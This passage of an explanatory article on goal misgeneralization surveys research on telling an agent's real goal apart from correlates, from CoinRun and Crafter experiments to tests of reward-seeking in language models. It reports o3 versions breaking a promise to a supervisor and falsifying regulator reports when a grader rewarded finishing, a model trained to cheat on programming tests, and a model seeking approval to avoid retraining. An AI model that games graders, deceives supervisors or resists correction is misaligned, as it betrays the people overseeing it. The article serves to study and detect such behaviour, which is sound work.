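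The test correctly separates the system that goes to the wrong place from the one that gets lost. But the result depends on which devices and goals the observer includes. The devices in this test couldn't sense their position, so none of them could reliably find a particular square from anywhere on the grid. The CoinRun agent might only go right and jump over obstacles. The test could classify it as a device if the observer's list of devices included that rule, or as an agent if the list of goals included being as far to the right as possible.

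Once the observer has decided that the system is an agent, the same formulas give the odds between any two goals:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{wall}\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid\text{coin})}{p(\tau\mid\text{wall})}\times\frac{\eta(\text{coin})}{\eta(\text{wall})}$$

While the coin lies against the wall, an agent with either goal would take the same path, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who starts out 90% confident that the agent wants the coin is still 90% confident after a million levels. Suppose the coin is then moved, and an agent that wants the coin would run past it only one time in 100, while an agent that wants the wall would nearly always run past it. After a single run past the coin, the observer's confidence that the agent wants the coin falls from 90% to about 8%.

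But goals with exceptions, like the one that changed at 57 obstacles, can still fit everything the agent has done. The grid experiment avoided such goals because its prior included only single squares as possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

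Moving the coin separates two possible ends in the environment. With a language model, researchers can separate them by changing what the model believes.

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores the answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

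An observer can state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. This sometimes works. One version of OpenAI's o3 model, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 when a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. But capable models often suspect a test and choose whatever they think will make a good impression. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model to believe that the grader had a particular preference, using about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and textbooks. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behavior from them.

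Teaching a model a single belief is not enough to show which end it has. If the model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. A similar inference occurred in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that the documents the model reads might also just make the style more salient.

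They solved this by training two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants $f$ and that another authority, such as the users or the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of } f \text{ in the first copy}-\text{rate of } f \text{ in the second copy}$$

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. If it only inferred that everyone wanted what the grader wanted, the other half of the documents would contradict that inference.

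To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained one model to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap on a point of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Models trained to please either the grader or the leadership also gave the expected results. A model trained to please users gave the expected result on only one of four sets of tasks, and leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's bias. Whatever the cause, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is easier to trust than the size of any one gap.

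They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

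| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. On coding-style questions, the average gap in the grader's favor across 14 sets of tasks also grew over the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. So the later model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

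The method can't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means. For example, the model might want approval only to avoid being retrained, so that it can keep some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both cases, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is monitoring them. One way to separate them would be to give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what approval leads to, such as whether the scores will affect the model. A model that wanted approval only as protection would have no reason to follow a grader whose scores changed nothing. If a model followed that grader anyway, it might want approval as an end, or it might be acting out of habit.

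A small gap could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader, or that it didn't recall the documents during the task, as often happened in some settings. The extra training might change more than the intended belief, and future models might recognize that belief as implanted. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers thought to include. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking comes from one training run.

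### Querying a predictor on constructed situations

If an agent has a separate part that predicts reward, engineers can query it directly, as they could with the coin agent's predictor. Language models of this kind have no such part.

An observer who changes only one feature of a situation at a time can misjudge what a reward predictor responds to. Suppose a predictor gives 1 if it detects a coin, a wall or both. If an engineer erases the coin from a training image that shows both, the rating stays the same, and the engineer might conclude that the coin doesn't matter. Erasing only the wall would suggest that the wall doesn't matter. To see that either one is enough, the engineer has to test images with both objects, only the coin, only the wall, and neither.

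In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) altered game states to see how an agent's critic valued them. The agent played Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, and had a critic but no reward predictor. They took 3,483 moments when the agent was about to mine its first diamond and made four versions of each by keeping or removing the diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. In 95.6% of cases, the critic gave its highest value estimate to the version with both. A critic that had only associated diamonds with reward would have rated a diamond highly even when the agent had no way to mine it.

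The same method showed that the critic uses the inventory as a shortcut for estimating future reward. Each achievement in Crafter earns a reward only once, so an agent with a full inventory usually has few rewards left to collect. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes from the same episode, and in 89.1% of pairs the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes. They warn that a critic that relies this heavily on one feature could misjudge situations where something else matters more.

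Inspecting the critic also helped to explain why the agent walked into lava and died in 69% of test episodes, which someone who only watched might have put down to a failure to recognize lava. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate of future reward was negative about 72% of the time, and the agent's food, water or energy was almost always close to running out. In this game, the agent loses reward when it loses health, whereas lava ends the episode without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava. So walking into lava was probably a means of avoiding losses. The critic's estimates alone wouldn't prove this, because the finished policy doesn't use them, but the result of changing the reward supports it.

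A critic is a poor guide to an agent's ends because it also values whatever leads to reward. Naderi and colleagues found that their critic usually gave a lower estimate to a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. They count this as a limitation of their method, but the lower estimate may not be a mistake, since an agent without a pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one. A reward predictor would avoid much of this confusion, but nobody appears to have published an equally systematic test of the reward head in a Dreamer agent.

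### Real crashes and imagined ones

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) examined the reward head of an agent that learned from recordings of people landing a simulated spacecraft. Crashing earns a reward of −100. Given a recorded crash, the reward head predicted about −80. When the world model predicted the same crash 25 steps ahead, the reward head predicted only −7 to −10. This happened in every training run they checked.

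The agent chooses its actions by imagining what follows, and this reward head predicts a penalty about a tenth as large for an imagined crash as for one in real images. Smolyanskiy and Shock think that the agent's planning therefore depends mostly on the small rewards it gets at every step for flying steadily toward the landing pad. An engineer who queried the reward head only on real images would conclude instead that the agent gives great weight to avoiding crashes. The imagined penalty may be smaller because the world model fails to generate a clear crash or because the reward head fails to recognize an imagined one, and the predicted rewards don't show which.

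*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) found a similar drift in a robot that pushes a cube. The world model's prediction of the learned reward was off by 7% of the reward's usual range one step ahead and by 43% seven steps ahead. Engineers should therefore query a planning agent's reward head on imagined states as well as real ones.

### Tracing which features drive a rating

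Engineers can also calculate the gradient of the rating, which measures how much the rating would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This doesn't require them to construct situations or guess which objects to move, but the gradient is easy to misread.

Langosco and colleagues used gradients to compare how much the wall and the coin influenced the CoinRun critic. The sign of an effect was often hard to interpret. For example, some buzzsaws seemed to raise the critic's estimate even though buzzsaws kill the agent, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect. The gradients alone couldn't rule out that the coin mattered too, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to some pixels, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the whole coin. Comparing images with and without a coin therefore gave clearer evidence.

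Another problem with gradients over the latent state is that they depend on the scale of the network's internal numbers. Suppose a reward head computes $3a+4b$ from two of these numbers. If we measure each number's share by its squared weight, $a$ accounts for 9/25, or 36%. If the network instead stores $a$ at a tenth of its former size and uses a weight of 30 to compensate, every rating stays the same, but the share of $a$ rises to 98%.

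Smolyanskiy and Shock measured how much of the reward head's gradient lies in directions that later observations could reveal. Halving the size of the network's memory raised this measure by 0.098, but by only 0.007 after they corrected for scale. The measure also rose when they restricted the reward head to the part of the latent state that new observations update directly, and about half of that rise remained after the correction in the pair of runs they checked. Retraining a reward head without part of its input can therefore show more than a gradient does, though the new head may have learned something different.

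To learn what a rating is about, engineers also have to know what the internal numbers stand for. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two world models that had learned the video games Breakout and Pong. Simple linear formulas could read the state of the game from the models' internal numbers fairly well, and changing those numbers changed the models' predictions accordingly. The study didn't include a reward head, but if engineers could find the numbers that stand for the coin in the same way, they could change only those and see how the reward head responds.

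A match between ratings and a known quantity also needs a baseline. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* compares the robot's average learned reward in each episode with the cube's final distance from its goal, and does the same for 20 untrained reward heads. This baseline is sensible because a random network's output may happen to vary with distance. But a trained head that passes this test might still be tracking something that moves with the cube, such as the robot's arm.

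Inspection also may not reveal how an agent will behave over hundreds of steps. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's experiments, planning with the learned model improved during training and then collapsed in five of eight otherwise identical runs, while the usual measures of prediction error kept improving. They screened 108 statistics computed from the models and the recordings, including several about the reward head. None reliably predicted which runs would collapse, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. They withdrew their claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that their gradient measure could pick out the good models. They now recommend letting the agent fly a small number of real landings.

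## What narrows the range of possible ends?

If an agent runs past the coin in a test, its engineers can retrain it on data that fit fewer goals. They can also concentrate training on the levels where it does worst, or keep several reward functions under consideration until they learn which one is right. These methods help in some cases, but none rules out a goal that earns full reward wherever the agent trains.

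### Moving the coin in some levels

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often they placed the coin randomly instead of at the end of the level. They found that placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran to the end without getting the coin, and that doing so in more levels reduced this further.

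The mouse in the maze was harder to correct. Enlarging the region where its cheese could lie from size 1 to size 16 made it better at finding cheese elsewhere, but only a large region stopped it from relying on location, possibly because cheese two squares from the corner barely conflicts with the goal of reaching the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner still ends up near the cheese. A coin near the start of a CoinRun level conflicts much more clearly with the goal of going right.

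The share of such levels matters because gradient descent learns slowly from rare examples. A single example of a bare wall with a reward of 0 is enough to rule out the two-weight predictor that rated the wall at 0.8, because only the weights $(1,\,0)$ fit both this example and the original levels. But if bare walls make up 1% of the examples that show either object, halving the wall's rating takes about 600 times as long as halving the initial error on the coin and wall together. At 10%, it takes about 65 times as long. With 1% bare walls, the average squared error falls to about 0.006 while the wall's rating is still near 0.8, so engineers who watch only the average may stop training too early.

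### Training on the worst levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training an agent to minimize its worst regret guards against this. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret in its worst level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\,G(\pi;\theta)$$

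If returns range from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the wall in 1% of training levels, an agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.01 in average return, so ordinary training may stop at that policy. After release, the coin may be away from the wall in 90% of levels. If the agent loses more than 0.8 in each of those, it loses more than 0.72 on average. The paper's theorem about ordinary training shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

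Minimax training can't stop at a policy of always running to the wall, because that policy has a regret close to 1 in some level with the coin moved, however rare such levels are. A policy that goes to the coin wherever it lies has no regret in any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within 0.02 of that, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 in every level, and so also on average over any mixture of those levels. This assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker if it can't.

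Training on the levels with the lowest return wouldn't give the same protection. In a maze where walls block off the cheese, every policy earns 0. Judging policies only by their lowest return would therefore rate them all equally, including one that always runs to the corner. Regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better in that maze, so every policy's regret there is 0.

In practice, a second program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The researchers tested two adversaries on the small grid versions of the mazes. One stores high-regret levels and has the agent replay them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. Both need an estimate of the best policy's return in a level. A simple estimate is the highest return the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated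 the best policy's true return with a graph algorithm.

Ordinary training worked only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels or more, but every regret-based method worked at 1%. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

These methods failed when no training level separated the cheese from the corner. The researchers had kept ACCEL from editing an ordinary level into one that did. When they allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if none of the original levels separated the two.

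ACCEL with the simple estimate did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. Chests were rare in the revealing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by luck, and the estimate of the best possible return was probably too low. For example, if an agent could open three chests but usually opens two and has never opened more, its estimated regret is 0, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that level.

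The method also needs correct rewards in the revealing levels, which the paper states as an assumption. An agent that trains in imagination may not have them. Its world model could generate levels with the coin moved, but its own reward head would score them. With the coin 3 steps away, the wall 5 steps away and a discount of 0.9, the regret under the wall-favoring predictor is 0 for going to the wall and about 0.33 for going to the coin. Minimax training on those scores would teach the agent to avoid the coin.

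### Keeping two reward functions

Engineers sometimes have images of a new situation but no rewards from it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the coin problem under these conditions. Their agent first learned which images came with a reward in levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two reward functions, one that rewarded getting the coin and one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end.

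ACE is proprietary, but Armstrong and colleagues say that it uses diversification, which means training several models to differ and then choosing one. They describe a published method of this kind, DivDis, which gives one network several output heads. Each head has to match the known labels, and training penalizes the heads for making related predictions on unlabeled data. For two reward heads $R_0$ and $R_1$, we could write this as minimizing

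$$\sum_{i=0}^{1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(R_i(s)-r)^2\big]+\lambda\,I_{\text{new}}(R_0;R_1)$$

The first part is the heads' error on the old images, where the reward $r$ is known. $I_{\text{new}}$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's rating of a new image reveals about the other's. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the new images show both the coin and the wall, only the coin, only the wall, or neither, equally often. If both heads respond to the coin, they always agree, and the mutual information is one bit, the most possible for yes-or-no ratings. If one responds to the coin and the other to the wall, the mutual information is zero.

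Armstrong and colleagues propose that a person could then choose between the two reward functions by looking at two pictures, each rated highly by a different function, and picking the one that shows success. This takes one bit of information. They trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the coin function as its reward. They also tested a "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the two functions without a person's choice.

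| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen with one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

An agent that isn't pursuing the coin often touches it on the way, so the ordinary agent's score of 59% doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. In one level, the coin lay behind the ordinary agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The agent with the chosen reward function went back for the coin. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins overall, though monsters and lava may have caused some of those failures.

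Asking a person is worthwhile when the agent can't satisfy both candidates. Suppose the coin and the wall are equally likely to be the right goal, the coin is 3 steps to the left, the wall is 5 steps to the right, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. With a discount of 0.9, going to the coin is worth 0.73 if the coin is the right goal and 0 if it isn't, or about 0.36 on average. An agent that asks first can expect about 0.66, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is below about 0.30. If the episode continued after the first object, the agent could visit the coin and then the wall, and get 0.73 if the coin was right or 0.31 if the wall was.

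Two heads can't represent every candidate. They might differ over the background color but agree on the wall, and then neither answer from the person would help. And if none of the agent's images show the coin and the wall apart, the penalty won't train the heads to distinguish them.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a group of predictors that learn the same task, usually from the same data but with different random seeds. Engineers normally combine their outputs instead of choosing one of them. They can also treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and subtract a penalty for it:

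$$\tilde r(s)=\bar r(s)-\kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

Here $\bar r(s)$ is the average rating of state $s$, $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward heads rate a patch of static at 0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0 and 0.15. The average is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.34, so with $\kappa=1$ the static's combined rating is about −0.06. A coin that all five heads rate at 0.9 keeps that rating. An agent that plans with the combined rating has no reason to seek the static, although one head rates it above the coin.

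This works well against accidental errors, which usually differ between networks, as in McKinney and colleagues' two-room environment. But suppose $K$ predictors share an error $b$ and also have independent individual errors that average zero, with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}$$

With $b=0.8$ and $v=0.04$, this is 0.68 for one predictor, 0.648 for five and 0.6404 for a hundred. Adding predictors does not reduce the 0.64 that comes from the shared error.

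The coin example shows how predictors can come to share an error. If two-weight predictors start at $(0,\,0)$ and train on levels with the coin against the wall, they all end at $(0.2,\,0.4)$. They give the bare wall the same rating, so the penalty is zero. If each starting weight is instead random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratings of the wall and of the coin each have a standard deviation of about 0.09. With $\kappa=1$, the penalty lowers the wall's rating from 0.8 to about 0.71 and the coin's from 0.2 to about 0.11, so an agent equally far from both still goes to the wall.

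If the starting weights vary ten times as much, the standard deviation rises to about 0.89, and both ratings fall below zero. The agent now avoids the wall, but it avoids the coin even more. The only thing it still rates highly is a coin against a wall, which all the predictors rate at 1. So the penalty can keep an agent away from things the predictors disagree about, but it can't show which predictor is right.

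Trained networks do seem to share errors of this kind. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the wrong goals appeared consistently across random seeds. Only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 white-line agents both navigated well and strongly preferred the white gem, and a random group of five would include that agent about 1% of the time. These experiments tested policies rather than reward heads, but engineers have little reason to expect five reward heads to disagree if the wall is easier for all of them to detect. Methods like DivDis penalize agreement for this reason. Penalizing a planner for departing from known behavior doesn't help either, because running to the wall is known behavior.

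### What the label-giver would say

The coin and the wall are easy to separate once someone thinks to do it. Other correlates are much harder to separate from the intended goal because they involve the source of the labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

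In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose every label in training is right. The AI may learn to report whether code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Either way, it gets a perfect score in training. The two differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that predicts the engineer would call that code correct, even if it had found the bug.

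Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions, or kinds of situation, available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ if both make the same policies best in all of them:

$$\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ in }\mathcal{S}$$

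They consider a training method that might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training. They prove that if pursuing $\tilde U$ in some other situation would lead to very bad results by the standard of $U$, the method might produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ there. For an AI trained on an evaluator's labels, this means the method may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest AI. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make some elsewhere.

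This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform equally well, and real methods have inductive biases. Checking a short program may be easier for a network to learn than modeling the engineer, but with a long program, imitating the engineer's quick inspection may be easier to learn than finding every bug. The theorem shows only that honesty isn't certain, and doesn't give its probability. It also assumes that agents choose the best policy under any change of conditions, and that the AI describes the world with the same variables as its developers.

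If the training data also includes code with subtle bugs, and the same engineer labels it, some of the labels will be wrong. If the engineer mislabels 10 pieces of code out of 1,000, an AI that always reports the truth agrees with 990 labels, while one that predicts the engineer's labels can agree with all 1,000 if the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Removing those 10 examples gives both AIs a perfect score again. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training includes learnable mistakes, every agent that does as well as possible simulates the evaluator.

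A better plan is to plant bugs, so that the label is right even where the engineer would have missed the problem. This rules out "what the engineer would say" but not "what the people who planted the bugs would say", which differs from the truth when the code has a bug that nobody planted or noticed. The difference is then limited to harder cases, which may be enough for many uses.

The same ambiguity affects rewards. Dreamer 4's reward head learned from a log of game events, so its training data fit both "mine a diamond" and "make the log record a diamond". The other remedies have the same problem. If the log supplies the rewards, an agent that always gets the log to record a diamond has no measured regret, so an adversary has nothing to correct. Keeping two reward functions helps only if the person choosing between them can recognize a false record. The difference between the two goals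 matters little while the agent can affect the log only by mining diamonds.

Friedl and colleagues' result covers training that depends only on the agent's behavior. They suggest that developers might also use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to give feedback on whether an AI reports what it believes.

### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

Even if moving the coin in a few levels helps, more varied training may not help more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

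If 1,000 training episodes all take place in one game, training can reinforce a habit peculiar to that game up to 1,000 times. If they are spread over 100 games, training can reinforce such a habit only about 10 times, but it can still reinforce a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that, up to 1,000 times. Each success with that strategy in one game also makes the agent more likely to use it in the others.

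A trait can spread even if nothing rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The researchers made another trait correlate with quality but left it out of the reward. It became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They describe such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

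$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is 1 for actions with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ is the share of actions with the trait, and $w$ is how strongly training favors each action. Suppose half the actions have the trait, training favors each action in proportion to its reward, and the average reward is 0.6 with the trait and 0.4 without it. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average reward 0.5, so the share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If no action has the trait, the covariance is zero and training can't increase it.

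This helps reconcile the prediction with the CoinRun result. Variety removes a correlate if the correlate fails to match the reward in some training environment. Suppose there are 100 correlates, and each environment has a 10% chance of separating any given one from the reward. On average, about 35 correlates are left after 10 environments, and about 0.5 after 50. No environment can separate the reward from itself, so seeking reward survives any amount of variety. The intended goal also survives if the rewards are always right, but if they are wrong in some environments, seeking reward does better than pursuing the intended goal.

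The CoinRun agent probably had no way to seek reward itself. It saw only the game screen, and nothing there represented the program that gave the rewards, so engineers could move the coin with little risk of training the agent to target that program. The risk is greater for language models because they can learn about graders from their training text and reason about them. More varied training may remove narrow wrong goals from these models while making a broad one, seeking reward itself, more common.

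How much diversity this would take depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor each time. We can't tell from a toy model whether any real training run is diverse enough for reward-seeking to dominate.

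Some good strategies are also general. "Do what the user is asking for" applies to as many tasks as "do what the grader rewards", so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favor the second. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that training could favor equally. It says that it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because some training techniques can make aligned motivations nearly as successful.

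The evidence from real models is mixed. When Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about the grader, the later versions sided with the grader more. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training, so the different results don't show whether variety was responsible. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for equally long, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, with equally reliable graders, and compare how far each copy sides with the grader.
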